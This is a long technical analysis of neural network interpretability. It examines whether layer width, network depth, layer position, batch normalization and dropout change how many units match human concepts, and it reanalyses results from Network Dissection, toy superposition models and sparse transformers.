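This change could produce detectors even without greater width. The fully connected layers hold more than nine tenths of AlexNet's weights, and they can build a scene from conv5 units that match no particular concept. Without them, conv5 feeds the class scores directly, so the convolutional layers have to build the scene. Averaging also discards position, because a single weight on the average treats a unit's activation the same at the top of the image as at the bottom, while a fully connected layer can treat the two differently.

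Neither paper describes the obvious control, a conv5 with 256 units and the same pooling. The networks with 768, 1,024 and 2,048 units presumably all have the pooled design, so comparing them would isolate the effect of width. The number of unique detectors hardly changed across these three networks. The large increase appears only in the comparison where both width and pooling change.

### What chance predicts for a wider layer

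Even with the right control, the number of unique detectors would rise if width had no effect on the individual unit. Suppose each unit has a probability p_c of becoming a detector of concept c, and that this probability is the same at every width and does not depend on the other units. A concept stays undetected only if all n units miss it, which happens with probability (1 − p_c)ⁿ. The expected number of unique detectors is therefore

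E[unique detectors] = Σ_c [1 − (1 − p_c)ⁿ]

The expected aligned share is the sum of the p_c, so it does not depend on n. The table covers layers in which 40% of units match a concept. In the "equal" columns, 100 concepts are equally likely, so each p_c is 0.004. In the "uneven" column, half of the aligned units match one of ten common concepts and the other half match one of 200 rare ones.

| Units in the layer | Aligned units | Unique detectors (equal) | Unique-detector ratio (equal) | Unique detectors (uneven) |
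|---|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 102 | 64 | 25% | 55 |
| 768 | 307 | 95 | 12% | 117 |
| 1,024 | 410 | 98 | 10% | 138 |
| 2,048 | 819 | 100 | 5% | 184 |

If all concepts are equally likely, tripling the layer from 256 to 768 units adds 31 unique detectors, and growing it to 2,048 units adds only five more. Bau and colleagues saw the same pattern in AlexNet, a clear rise and then a plateau, but in the calculation the units are no cleaner in the wide layer than in the narrow one. The rise is also much larger than chance variation between training runs would explain, since a 256-unit layer of this kind would usually have within about four of the expected 64 unique detectors.

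The other two summaries do not settle the question either. The number of aligned units triples when the layer's width does, so the increase in detector units that Bau and colleagues report is evidence of cleaner units only if it was more than threefold. The unique-detector ratio falls by half, but this is not evidence that the units are worse.

The plateau is more informative than the rise because it depends on how evenly concepts are spread. The uneven column has no plateau because rare concepts keep turning up, and its count grows by more than half between 768 and 2,048 units. Real layers are probably closer to the uneven column. The AlexNet trained on Places had 81 object-detecting units that covered 40 different objects, which is what a pool of about 50 equally likely objects would give. But a ResNet-152 trained on Places covered 84 objects, so a pool of 50 is too small, at least for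 that network. If AlexNet has a similar supply of rare concepts, the units beyond 768 must have either matched concepts less often or kept repeating the common ones, and one of the limits that Zhou and colleagues suggest would be real.

### Measurements that would separate the two

One useful measurement is the share of units that match human concepts at each width, using the pooled design throughout and several training runs per width. If that share rises from, say, 40% to 55%, the units have changed.

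Another approach is to compare layers at equal numbers of units. This means drawing 256 of the wide layer's 768 units at random, counting the unique detectors among them, and averaging the count over many draws. Ecologists use this method, called rarefaction, to compare species counts from samples of different sizes. If width has no effect on the individual unit, the average must match the count of an ordinary 256-unit layer, however unevenly the units are spread across concepts. A higher average would mean that the wide layer's units match concepts more often or repeat each other less.

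Both measurements still depend on the IoU cutoff, and many units score close to it. The distribution of best IoU across units would show whether the wide layer has many good detectors or just many borderline ones.

### Why more units could give cleaner ones

There is a theoretical reason to expect a real effect of width. If polysemantic units come from superposition, fewer features should have to share units in a wider layer. This is hard to test on AlexNet because nobody knows which features it uses. Jermyn, Schiefer and Hubinger (2022) avoided this problem in *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models* by inventing the features themselves.

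Their data had 512 features. In each example, a feature was absent with probability 63/64 and otherwise had a random strength between 0 and 1, so about eight features were present at a time. A fixed random matrix squeezed the 512 strengths into 64 numbers, and the network had to recover the original 512 from them. Between input and output was one layer of neurons, whose number the researchers could vary freely. To score neuron i, they switched on one feature at a time and divided its strongest response by the sum of its responses to all features:

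r_i = max_j h_i(F_j) / Σ_j h_i(F_j)

Here h_i(F_j) is the neuron's activation when only feature j is present. (The full formula ignores negative activations and adds a tiny constant to avoid division by zero.) A neuron that responds to a single feature scores 1, and one that responds equally to ten features scores 0.1. The researchers called a neuron monosemantic if it scored above 0.999.

Wider layers had more monosemantic neurons, but the share of neurons that were monosemantic peaked at 512 neurons, or one per feature, and then fell. Jermyn and colleagues suspect that longer training would have raised the share in the widest networks. Some decline is to be expected, though, because a layer with more units than useful concepts can reach a high share only if several units match the same concept. In one network with 1,024 neurons, 503 features had one monosemantic neuron each and five had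 two. Only 513 neurons, half of the layer, were monosemantic, although nearly every feature had at least one. A constant or falling aligned share therefore does not prove that width failed to help.

### The same width with different training

In these toy networks, width allowed neurons to each respond to a single feature but didn't guarantee it. Jermyn and colleagues trained the same 1,024-neuron network at different learning rates, which set how far each training step moves the weights, and all versions reached the same loss (the error that training minimises). At high learning rates most features had their own neuron, while at low ones many neurons responded to a large fraction of the features.

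The initial biases also mattered. A neuron's bias is a constant added to its weighted sum, and monosemantic neurons had negative biases. A negative bias keeps a neuron inactive until its input is strong, which filters out weak interference from other features. The researchers therefore started all biases near −1 and let them drift slowly towards zero until the neurons began to activate. These networks became highly monosemantic at every learning rate they tried. Many neurons were monosemantic even in layers with fewer neurons than features, which did not happen when the biases started near zero.

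The effect on the loss did depend on width. Networks with negative starting biases had a lower loss than the others when they had more than 512 neurons, but a slightly higher loss when they had 256 to 512. Jermyn and colleagues tentatively suggest that giving each feature its own neuron is the natural solution when there are enough neurons, and that polysemantic neurons are a workaround for having too few.

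Widening the layer does not remove other bottlenecks. The input had only 64 numbers, and almost no monosemantic neurons remained when about 128 features were present at once. The method was also less reliable on the harder task of computing absolute values. A negative starting bias was not enough there, and the researchers also had to slow the bias's drift or raise the learning rate.

In the toy networks, changing the learning rate alone drastically changed the number of monosemantic neurons at equal loss. Researchers often adjust the learning rate when they change a network's size, so a difference between a narrow and a wide real network could come from the width or the learning rate.

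### Ample width without clean units

In *Revenge of Monosemanticity*, Abedsoltan, Boix-Adsera and colleagues (2026) used networks with far more neurons than concepts. Each input was a list of 60 numbers and belonged to one of 25 clusters. A different one of the 60 numbers determined the correct output in each cluster, and the networks were not given the cluster labels. The single hidden layer had 4,096 neurons, about 164 per cluster.

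The researchers counted a neuron as specialized if its weights pointed almost entirely (a cosine of at least 0.9) along two directions tied to a single cluster, one that identifies the cluster and one that determines its output. They checked whether more than half of a specialized neuron's squared activation came from its own cluster. They repeated the experiment with four activation functions, the rules that turn a neuron's weighted sum into its output. ReLU sets negative values to zero, GELU is similar but smooth, and ReGLU and SwiGLU multiply two weighted sums after transforming one of them.

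| Activation function | Active neurons | Specialized (share of active) | Specialized and mostly active on own cluster (share of active) | The same (share of all 4,096) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 3,879 | 15.7% | 10% | 9.8% |
| GELU | 431 | 77.7% | 36% | 3.7% |
| ReGLU | 406 | 44.3% | 42% | 4.2% |
| SwiGLU | 249 | 57.7% | 41% | 2.5% |

The last two columns are products of the averages that Abedsoltan and colleagues report over three training runs. They define "active" neurons as the smallest set that accounts for 99.9% of the layer's total importance.

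The specialization is real, because neurons with randomly turned weights almost never passed the 0.9 threshold. But spare width alone did not make most of the neurons clean. With ReLU, five in six active neurons failed the test, even though the layer had many times more neurons than clusters. A network may need several neurons to approximate each cluster's rule, which is a curve, so 25 clean neurons would probably not have been enough. In the table, ReLU has the lowest share of clean neurons among active neurons but the highest among all 4,096, because the other three functions leave about nine tenths of the layer nearly idle. ReGLU and SwiGLU neurons have two sets of weights that must both pass the test, so their figures are not strictly comparable with the others.

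### More neurons with the same number of weights

Widening a layer normally adds weights as well as units, so any benefit might come from the extra capacity. Kong, Subramanian and colleagues (2025), in *Expand Neurons, Not Parameters*, held the number of non-zero weights fixed. They trained a small network, then split each neuron into α sub-neurons, each keeping the weights from a different part of the input. They removed the smallest weights to offset the additional output connections, and trained both the split network and the original further.

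The simplest task was a logical formula with eight clauses of four variables each, which is true if all four variables in at least one clause are true. Each clause is a feature by construction. A network with eight neurons reached 78.7% accuracy. Splitting every neuron in two so that the variables of each clause stayed together raised accuracy to 99.4%, and splitting at random raised it to 88.7%.

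A short calculation explains why even random splits can help. Two clauses of k variables interfere in a neuron if it reads all 2k of their variables. After a random split, a sub-neuron reads each variable with probability 1/α, so it reads all 2k with probability α^(−2k). There are α times as many sub-neurons as there were neurons, so the expected number of collisions changes by a factor of

α · α^(−2k) = α^(−(2k−1))

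With α = 2 and k = 4, this is 1/128. However, splitting a neuron can separate a clause's variables, and a sub-neuron can detect a clause by itself only if it reads all four. If each neuron's 32 inputs are divided at random into two equal halves, the chance that one of the halves contains a given clause is about 10%. With eight neurons, roughly two in five clauses would have no sub-neuron that reads all four variables. This may be why random splitting helped so much less than splitting by clause.

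The gains shrank as the original network got wider, as expected if the problem is a shortage of neurons. For a network with eight neurons, the gains grew with the number of clauses up to about 16 and then levelled off. Kong and colleagues also found higher accuracy in image classifiers, including one trained together with its convolutional layers. They measured interference directly on the logical task and found that, after splitting, the weight patterns of different clauses overlapped less and each clause had more of the layer's capacity to itself.

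With the number of weights fixed, each neuron in a wider layer receives fewer inputs, so the benefit could come from sparser connections as much as from additional neurons. Kong and colleagues also did not test whether neurons in wider layers matched named human concepts better, and lower interference between features does not by itself show that they did.

Jermyn and colleagues had tried something similar, giving wide layers random sparse connections from the start of training, but the loss rose so much that ordinary dense layers did better for the same amount of computation. The timing may explain the difference. Kong and colleagues usually split a network that had nearly finished learning, so its sub-neurons started from useful weights.

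### Wide and narrow layers across 835 networks

The broadest evidence for real image networks comes from Zimmermann and colleagues, who compared each layer's average machine interpretability score (MIS) with its width relative to the rest of its network. Unlike the number of unique detectors, this average does not automatically rise when a layer has more units.

In convolutional and linear layers, relative width and MIS had a Pearson correlation of 0.94 and a Spearman correlation of 0.70. Pearson correlation measures how close the points lie to a straight line, while Spearman correlation uses only their order. In batch-normalization layers, which rescale the output of another layer, the Pearson correlation was 0.41 and the Spearman correlation was 0.50.

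These correlations look stronger than they are because the researchers sorted the layers into five groups by width and correlated the group averages. Averaging removes nearly all the variation between individual layers. If width had a correlation of only 0.1 with MIS across single layers, and each group contained 2,000 layers, the correlation across the five averages would typically be about 0.97. A value of 0.94 therefore indicates a trend, but not that width explains much about any particular layer.

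With only five points, the order could also easily be due to chance. A random order of five values has a rank correlation of 0.70 or higher 12% of the time (14 of the 120 possible orders), and 0.50 or higher 22.5% of the time.

The larger problem is that the trend could partly reflect depth, because convolutional networks usually get wider towards the output and MIS also varies with a layer's position. Zimmermann and colleagues note this possible confounder and treat the result only as a hint that widening layers might make a network more interpretable. A cleaner test would compare layers at the same position in networks that differ only in width.

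### Width and sparsity in a language model

Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, ran this kind of comparison on small language models. They trained 35 five-layer transformers on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories written by GPT-4. The number of neurons in each MLP layer ranged from 1 to 64 times the hidden size, which is the number of values that represent a token between layers (here 256). In some models, each MLP layer also kept only its K largest activations for each token and set the rest to zero.

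The language model GPT-4o-mini read the text that most strongly activated a neuron and wrote a description. It then used only this description to judge which of 20 new examples activated the neuron (ten did). The neuron's score is the share of examples judged correctly, and guessing gives 0.5. Scores were averaged over 100 randomly chosen neurons.

| Model | Neurons per layer | Score | 95% interval |
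|---|---|---|---|
| Dense, 1 × hidden size | 256 | 0.565 | 0.51–0.61 |
| Dense, 4 × hidden size | 1,024 | 0.605 | 0.55–0.65 |
| Dense, 32 × hidden size | 8,192 | 0.667 | 0.61–0.72 |
| Sparse (K = 8), 32 × hidden size | 8,192 | 0.866 | 0.82–0.91 |

Among the dense models, which have no limit on active neurons, the score rises with width, by 0.102 from 256 to 8,192 neurons. Judging by the intervals, the standard error of this increase is about 0.04, so the increase is probably not due only to which neurons the researchers sampled. Neither of the two smaller steps, from 256 to 1,024 or from 1,024 to 8,192, is convincing alone. The intervals cover only the uncertainty from sampling neurons. All 35 models used the same random seed and data order, so it is unknown how much the scores would change with a different seed or order.

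Limiting the widest of these models to eight active neurons per token (K = 8) raised the score by another 0.199, about twice as much as the 32-fold increase in width. Korznikov and colleagues therefore credit the gain to sparsity. But the comparison lacks a narrow model with the same limit, so it cannot show whether sparsity raises the score without width. The two are hard to separate in this design because widening the layer at a fixed K makes the average neuron more selective. With K = 8, the average neuron is active on at most 3.1% of tokens in a layer of 256 neurons, but on at most 0.1% in a layer of 8,192.

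Part of the sparse model's lead may also come from the test. Like OpenAI's explanation score, it can show that a description is too broad only if one of the inactive examples fits that description, which is less likely the less often a neuron is active. Korznikov and colleagues also examined 20 of the sparse model's neurons by hand and found a specific concept for each, such as loud noises or the moral at the end of a story.

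Width does have a clear role in making sparsity affordable. Across the 35 models, the loss roughly followed

loss ≈ 1.696 · M^(−0.038) · K^(−0.015)

where M is the width as a multiple of the hidden size. Tightening the limit from 64 active neurons to eight raises the loss, but making the layer about 2.3 times as wide cancels this. The sparse model with 8,192 neurons had about the same loss as the dense one with 1,024. Very wide and very sparse layers do waste units, however. At 64 times the hidden size and K = 8, 22.9% of neurons were dead, against 3.5% at 32 times.

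Korznikov and colleagues also compressed a wide layer into a narrower one. They trained a dense layer of 1,024 neurons to produce the same outputs from the same inputs as a sparse layer of 8,192 neurons, with a normalized error of 0.078. They then traced which neurons in the two layers were active together. Each original neuron sent 80% of its signal to about 20 neurons in the small layer, and each small-layer neuron drew 80% of its signal from about 150 original ones. One small-layer neuron combined body parts, verbs after "they", the words "again" and "in", and expressions of time.

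Superposition predicts this mixing when a layer has too few neurons. But the small layer also had no limit on how many neurons could be active, and the researchers don't describe a layer with all 8,192 neurons and no such limit. The mixing could therefore come from the loss of sparsity as well as from the loss of width.

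## Network depth and the position of a layer

"Depth" can mean the number of layers in a network or the position of one layer within it. Zhou and colleagues found more object and scene detectors in the later layers of AlexNet, VGG-16, GoogLeNet and ResNet-152. This difference between layers does not establish their conclusion that greater network depth encourages more complex concepts. If a unit's chance of matching a concept depended only on its layer's relative position in the network, a 20-layer network and a 200-layer network would have the same overall share of matching units, even though the later layers of both would have a higher share than the earlier ones.

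### Five architectures compared

Zhou and colleagues compared the last convolutional layers of five networks. ResNet had the most unique detectors, followed by DenseNet, VGG, GoogLeNet and AlexNet. They note that deeper architectures seem more interpretable, but that layer structure also differs between architectures. VGG had the highest unique-detector ratio.

They give layer widths only for AlexNet, so the other figures in the table are those of the standard designs.

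| Network | Rank by unique detectors | Layers with weights | Units in last convolutional layer | Activation map | What follows the layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 | 1 | 152 | 2,048 | 7 × 7 | average pooling, one layer |
| DenseNet-161 | 2 | 161 | 2,208 | 7 × 7 | average pooling, one layer |
| VGG-16 | 3 | 16 | 512 | 14 × 14 | three fully connected layers |
| GoogLeNet | 4 | 22 | 1,024 | 7 × 7 | average pooling, one layer |
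| AlexNet | 5 | 8 | 256 | 13 × 13 | three fully connected layers |

These five networks fall in the same order whether sorted by depth or by width, so any ranking of them fits both explanations equally well. The actual ranking has a rank correlation of 0.80 with both depth and width, and 8 of the 120 possible orders (7%) would do at least as well. DenseNet's place in the table is also a little misleading, because its last layer passes on the outputs of many earlier layers, which means its 2,208 units come from different depths.

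ResNet could detect more kinds of objects than AlexNet just because its layer is wider, even if its units are no better. When both networks were trained on Places, ResNet had 774 object-detecting units covering 84 objects, and AlexNet had 81 covering 40. A random eighth of the ResNet layer would have 256 units, as many as AlexNet's layer, and about 97 of them would detect an object. If the 774 units were spread evenly over the 84 objects, those 97 would cover about 59 objects. If nearly all 774 detected the same object, the 97 would cover only about 11. AlexNet's 40 is between these two figures, so the counts aren't enough to determine which network would cover more objects at equal width.

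The aligned share avoids this problem. The share of units that detect objects is higher in ResNet than in AlexNet with either training set. It is more than twice as high with ImageNet training, but with Places training the gap is only about two standard errors.

The gap between VGG and AlexNet is the best evidence that something other than width matters. VGG's layer is twice as wide and has a higher ratio of unique detectors to units, so it must have more than twice as many unique detectors. Doubling a layer's width without changing its units can at most double the expected number of unique detectors. The two networks have similar map sizes and the same kind of layers on top. VGG has twice as many layers as AlexNet, which might explain the difference, but so might its smaller filters.

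GoogLeNet is deeper and wider than VGG but has fewer unique detectors, possibly because its coarser activation map lowers the IoU for small objects and parts. Large objects are affected less. Zhou and colleagues report units with IoUs above 0.25 for buses and airplanes in ResNet and DenseNet, whose activation maps are as coarse as GoogLeNet's. Average pooling could increase the number of unique detectors. ResNet, DenseNet and GoogLeNet have only one layer after it, so their convolutional units must perform computations that AlexNet and VGG can perform in their fully connected layers.

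A human study by Zimmermann and colleagues gives little support to the idea that deeper networks are easier to interpret. They included GoogLeNet, ResNet-50, WideResNet-50 and DenseNet-201 partly to compare widths and depths. Most differences between the nine networks were not statistically significant, and no newer network was easier to interpret than GoogLeNet, which also has the highest average machine interpretability score (MIS) of all 835 networks. However, they chose the number of units per network to detect a gap of about ten percentage points, so they could have missed a smaller benefit of depth. The human score also doesn't measure variety, so a network could gain many new kinds of detectors without any change in its average score.

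None of these networks was built to vary depth alone. A cleaner comparison is possible because Zimmermann and colleagues computed MIS for ResNets with 18, 34, 50, 101 and 152 layers that share a training recipe. The last layer has 512 units in the two shallowest networks and 2,048 in the other three. Comparing the two shallowest networks with each other, and the three deeper ones with each other, would therefore hold both training and the width of the last layer fixed.

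### From colours to objects within AlexNet

Comparing layers within one network removes much of the confounding, because every layer has the same training data and task. In their human check of Network Dissection, Zhou and colleagues counted the interpretable units in each AlexNet layer, meaning the units with a valid human-written phrase. The last three columns divide each layer's interpretable units.

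| Layer | Interpretable units | Share of layer | Colours and textures | Materials and parts | Objects and scenes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| conv1 | 57 of 96 | 59% | 96% | 0% | 4% |
| conv2 | 126 of 256 | 49% | 78% | 2% | 21% |
| conv3 | 247 of 384 | 64% | 44% | 6% | 50% |
| conv4 | 258 of 384 | 67% | 35% | 10% | 55% |
| conv5 | 194 of 256 | 76% | 18% | 12% | 70% |

The increase from 49% in conv2 to 76% in conv5 is more than six standard errors, so chance variation among units does not explain it. The fall from conv1 to conv2 is less certain, because conv1 has only 96 units. Conv4 has the most matching units, but only because it has more units in total than conv5.

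From conv1 to conv5, the kind of concept that units match changes much more than the share of units that match one. In conv1, nearly every interpretable unit responds to a colour or texture, while in conv5 seven in ten respond to an object or scene. This is expected, because a conv1 unit receives input from a patch of the image too small to contain most objects, and each later layer combines patches into larger ones.

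Network Dissection exaggerates the rise because its labels are worse in early layers. Raters accepted 37% of its labels in conv1, 54% to 59% in the three middle layers, and 71% in conv5. Multiplying the acceptance rate by the share of interpretable units gives a rough estimate of the share of all units with a label that people accept. For the automatic labels, this estimate rises from 22% in conv1 to 54% in conv5, a factor of 2.4. For the human phrases, it rises from 49% to 69%, a factor of 1.4.

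Counting unique detectors favours later layers even more, because Broden has 1,052 names for objects and scenes but only 58 for colours and textures. The 36 colour units in conv1 can add at most 11 unique detectors, whereas the 114 object units in conv5 could each detect a different object. An early layer full of clean colour units would therefore still score low on this measure.

### Layer position in 835 networks

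MIS has no list of concepts, so it should not favour objects over colours in this way. Zimmermann and colleagues left out the first and last layers of each network and plotted the average MIS of each remaining layer against its relative depth, from 0 for the first to 1 for the last. Scores start high, fall over the first fifth of the network, rise steadily and then drop in the last tenth. AlexNet's human shares also dip early and then rise, but they do not fall at the end. In language models, explanation scores decline in later layers.

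They sorted the layers into 30 equal groups by relative depth and calculated correlations for both the group averages and the individual layers. Normalization layers have their own rows because their units may behave differently.

| Type of layer | Rank correlation, 30 group averages | Rank correlation, individual layers |
|---|---|---|
| Convolutional and linear | 0.85 | 0.43 |
| Batch normalization | 0.77 | 0.35 |
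| Layer normalization | 0.85 | 0.45 |
| Group normalization | 0.00 | −0.03 |

A correlation of 0.85 across 30 groups is very unlikely to be due to chance, unlike the width trend, which rested on five groups. But averaging within groups again makes the relation look stronger than it is. Without the grouping, the Pearson correlation for convolutional and linear layers falls from 0.85 to 0.38, and position accounts for about 14% of the variation between layers rather than 72%.

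The individual-layer figures also help to separate position from width. Relative width has a Pearson correlation of only 0.26 with MIS across individual convolutional and linear layers, compared with 0.38 for relative depth. If width affected MIS only because later layers tend to be wider, the correlations would satisfy

r(width, MIS) = r(depth, MIS) · r(width, depth)

If the relations are linear, a layer's position could account for the whole width trend, provided that width and position have a correlation of 0.26 / 0.38 = 0.68. This is plausible for convolutional networks that widen towards the output. Width cannot account for the whole position trend, because that would require a correlation of 0.38 / 0.26 = 1.46, which is impossible. This weakens the suggestion by Zimmermann and colleagues that wider layers, rather than more of them, might make a network easier to interpret.

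The average curve describes some networks better than others. Every layer counts as one data point, so a network with 200 layers has ten times as much influence on the curve as one with 20. Linear layers had the highest average MIS, followed by convolutional, batch-normalization and layer-normalization layers. The differences were small but statistically significant. A curve for all types together could rise or fall just because the mix of layer types changes from early to late in a network, so the separate rows for each type are useful.

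### Why people's scores show so little

The human study seems to contradict this trend. Zimmermann and colleagues averaged the human scores of each layer's units and found no substantial correlation between this average and the layer's position in seven of the nine networks. The exceptions were the two networks trained with CLIP on captioned images. The rank correlation was 0.64 for the CLIP vision transformer and 0.39 for the CLIP ResNet-50, compared with 0.26 and 0.16 for the same architectures trained on ImageNet. In the other five networks it was between −0.16 and 0.28.

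Much of the disagreement could come from how few units people judged. The researchers tested 84 units per network, choosing a layer at random before picking each unit. ResNet-50 has more than a hundred convolution and normalization layers, so this method would sample about 60 of them, and about two thirds of those would have only one tested unit. The "layer average" for those layers would be that unit's score, which may be far from typical of the layer.

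How much this weakens a correlation depends on two spreads. Let s be the standard deviation of the true layer averages, u that of individual unit scores within a layer, and m the number of tested units per layer. Then approximately

observed correlation = true correlation · s / √(s² + u²/m)

In the pilot for the human study, the standard deviation of the scores was 0.15, which can serve as u. There is no published value for s, but 0.05 is a reasonable guess because the group averages in the MIS plot lie roughly between 0.77 and 0.9. If the true correlation were 0.43, as for MIS, sampling one unit per layer would reduce it to 0.14, and sampling five would reduce it to 0.26. The correlations for the ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 and vision transformer are almost exactly these values. The transformer has only 12 blocks, and the researchers sampled units only from its feedforward layers, so each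 layer contributed several units. The close match is partly luck, since s is a guess, but it shows that correlations this weak are compatible with the MIS trend.

The high scores at the beginning of the network and the drop at the end lower the correlation further, because a rank correlation measures only whether scores tend to rise or fall from start to end. A network could therefore have large, regular differences between layers and still have a correlation near zero.

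Neither explanation accounts for the CLIP transformer, whose correlation is higher than the MIS trend. Zimmermann and colleagues suggest that training on very large datasets may make later layers easier to interpret and early ones harder. But the two CLIP networks were also trained on a different task, so dataset size may not be the cause.

How interpretable a unit seems also depends on what people are shown, especially in early layers. In *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model*, Kim, Kim and colleagues studied transformers, which divide an image into a grid of patches. They used sparse autoencoders, small additional networks that rewrite a layer's activations as a larger set of rarely active features. Many early-layer features looked uninterpretable until the raters saw the most active patch along with the whole image. One feature in the first layer responds to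 L-shaped corners, but only if the corner lies within a single patch. Hardly anyone would find such a corner in the two-choice task, which shows whole photographs. DreamSim also compares whole images, so MIS probably misses such features too. Colours are easier to notice across a whole image, which might explain why scores are high at the very start of the network and fall just after.

Kim and colleagues had raters judge 640 displays per layer with the patches visible. The raters did not know whether each display came from a raw neuron or an autoencoder feature. Ratings were now generally lower in the middle layers than in early and late ones, and features scored higher than neurons in every layer. As in AlexNet, the features progressed from colours and lines to objects. Those in the middle layers often stood for something abstract, such as the narrow space between two objects or a vanishing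 point, which raters found hard to recognise. A low score there does not necessarily mean that a unit or feature mixes unrelated concepts, because some respond to one consistent thing that people rarely have a reason to name.

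## Batch normalization and dropout

Batch normalization and dropout change how a network trains, but not what a trained network of the same design can compute. Engineers switch dropout off after training, and batch normalization then becomes a fixed rescaling of each unit. If either technique changes the number of concept-aligned units, it must be because training arrives at different weights.

Ioffe and Szegedy introduced batch normalization in 2015 to speed up training. A network trains on batches of images, 256 at a time in the AlexNets below. For each convolutional unit, the method calculates the mean μ and variance σ² of the activations over all positions of all images in the batch. It then replaces each activation x with

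y = γ · (x − μ) / √(σ² + ε) + β

Training adjusts γ and β, one pair per unit, and the small constant ε prevents division by zero. After training, fixed averages replace the batch values of μ and σ².

Dropout sets a randomly chosen share of a layer's activations, often half, to zero at each training step. Later layers therefore cannot rely on any single activation, which reduces overfitting, the tendency to memorise the training examples. AlexNet uses dropout in its first two fully connected layers, fc6 and fc7.

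### The test on AlexNet

Bau and colleagues tested both techniques on an AlexNet trained on Places205, a dataset of 2.4 million photographs of 205 kinds of scene. They retrained the network from new random weights, and also trained one version without dropout and another with batch normalization at every convolutional layer. They then ran Network Dissection on conv5.

| Network | Accuracy | Result in conv5, compared with the baseline |
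|---|---|---|
| Three reruns with new random weights | about 50.0% each | similar numbers of unique detectors and of aligned units |
| No dropout in fc6 and fc7 | 49.2% | more texture detectors, fewer object detectors |
| Batch normalization on all five convolutional layers | 50.5% | clearly fewer detectors |

The network with batch normalization was the most accurate and had the fewest detectors. Bau and colleagues therefore warn against judging a representation by accuracy alone. They plot the counts in a bar chart, and in the text they describe the drop in detectors only as significant.

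The project page by Bau and colleagues lists four reruns of the baseline network, but only one network with batch normalization and one without dropout. The reruns show how much the number of units matching a concept varies by chance, but each modified network appears to have been trained only once. MIT CSAIL's results page *102/256 units covering 64 concepts with IoU ≥ 0.04* covers the same baseline after 1.2 million training steps, four times the usual number. If each of 256 units independently had a 40% chance of matching a concept, close to the share on that page, the count would have a standard deviation of about 8 units between runs. Chance could then explain a drop of five units but would be unlikely to explain a drop of 30.

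This matters most for the dropout result, which is a shift between two categories rather than a general decline. If only a handful of units changed category, another run might reverse the shift. Dropout also acted on fc6 and fc7, which come after conv5, so removing it could affect conv5 only through the error signals passed back from those layers during training. Bau and colleagues do not explain the loss of object detectors. One possible reason is that dropout forces each fully connected neuron to be useful without its neighbours, and a conv5 unit that already detects an object is easier for one neuron to use.

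### What rescaling does to a unit's label

Bau and colleagues suggest that batch normalization lowers the count because it "whitens" the activations of each layer, which makes it easy for the network to rotate the axes during training. Rotating the axes of conv5 destroys most of its detectors, so a partial rotation would explain the drop.

Whitening a layer, in the strict sense, means giving every unit the same variance and removing all correlation between units. Removing the correlation requires mixing units. Suppose two units have activations a and b, each with variance 1, and their correlation is 0.6. The whitening that changes them least replaces a with 1.19a − 0.40b and b with 1.19b − 0.40a, so each new unit contains some of the other. Batch normalization uses a separate mean and variance for each unit and never combines units, so it would leave a and b unchanged, with a correlation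 of 0.6.

A positive rescaling by itself also leaves a unit's label unchanged, provided that Network Dissection reads the unit before the network sets negative values to zero. The method chooses the cutoff T so that a unit exceeds it at 0.5% of positions. If the layer multiplies every activation by a positive γ and adds β, the cutoff moves along with them:

P(γa + β > γT + β) = P(a > T) = 0.005

The same positions are therefore active before and after. Enlarging the map doesn't change this, because interpolation takes weighted averages whose weights add up to 1. The active region, its IoU with every concept and the unit's label stay the same. But if the method reads the unit after negative values have become zero, the edges of the active region can move. Between neighbouring positions with activations of 10 and −10, the interpolated values fall to a cutoff of 5 a quarter of the way across,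 or halfway across if the −10 has become 0. Adding β changes which activations are negative, so a unit whose IoU is close to 0.04 could gain or lose its label.

The same argument applies to the whole network. In the usual design, batch normalization comes directly after a convolution, which is a weighted sum plus a bias. After training, an engineer can multiply the convolution's weights by γ/√(σ² + ε), adjust its bias to match, and delete the normalization step without changing any output. The result is an ordinary AlexNet whose training led to different weights.

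A negative γ has a larger effect because it turns the unit's strongest activations before normalization into its weakest afterwards. Network Dissection would therefore label the unit differently before and after normalization. Bau and colleagues do not specify where they read conv5 in the normalized network. If they read it before normalization, units with a negative γ could have contributed to the drop. Counting the negative values of γ would settle whether they did.

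### Whether training rotates the axes

Batch normalization does not itself rotate the units' axes, so Bau and colleagues' explanation depends on what happens during training. Suppose one unit varies between 0 and 100 and another between 0 and 1. If training rotated the two axes by 45 degrees, both new units would mostly reflect the first one, and the next layer would have to recover the second from a small difference between two large numbers. When normalization gives both units similar ranges, the next layer can use the rotated pair about as easily as the original. This removes an obstacle to rotation but does not push training toward it.

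Whether the network can rotate freely also depends on what follows the normalization. If two layers with weights W and V have no activation function between them, the output for input x is VWx, and the weights QW and VQᵀ give the same output for any rotation Q. Plain gradient descent, which moves each weight in proportion to its effect on the error, preserves this relation at every step, so a run that starts from rotated weights is an exact rotated copy of the original run. If the starting weights come from a normal distribution with equal variance, every rotation of them is equally likely, so the units should match concepts no better than random directions do.

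A function that acts on each unit separately breaks this symmetry. For example, setting negative values to zero turns the activations (1, −1) into (1, 0). If the layer first rotates its axes by 45 degrees, the same activations could become (0, −1.41), which the function turns into (0, 0). The result depends on the choice of axes, which gives the units a special role. In the networks of Abedsoltan and colleagues, changing only the activation function greatly changed the share of specialized neurons.

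Other parts of training can also break the rotational symmetry. Optimizers such as Adam scale the step for each weight by the recent size of that weight's gradient, and this scaling depends on the axes. Batch normalization divides each unit's values by their standard deviation, and dropout removes whole units, so both treat the units as special axes.

However, special axes need not match human concepts. Training can favour units that each carry one concept or units that each carry a little of many, and the choice of axes matters in both cases. The symmetry argument therefore does not determine whether batch normalization raises or lowers the count.

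Two measurements would test the rotation explanation. The first is a search over all directions in conv5. If normalization only rotated the axes, the search should find as many concepts as in the baseline, even though single units match fewer, but if the network learned different features, it should find fewer. The second is to apply a further random rotation and count the remaining detectors. This rotation should remove few detectors if training has already thoroughly mixed the layer, and most of them if the units still have a special alignment.

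### Other ways training could lower the count

Batch normalization might also make it harder to learn detectors for rare concepts. If a unit is active on 1% of images, a batch of 256 contains 2.6 such images on average, and about 8% of batches contain none. The standard deviation that the layer divides by depends heavily on this count and would typically vary by about 30% between batches, so the same response would be scaled differently depending on the other images in the batch. For a unit active on half of the images, the standard deviation would vary by less than 1%. The noise would therefore favour units that respond to many images over units that respond to few, although measuring its effect on the number of detectors would need a separate experiment.

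The normalized network's lower count could also reflect faster learning, which would put it further along in training after the same number of steps. This is less likely because the baseline still had 102 aligned units covering 64 concepts after four times the usual training.

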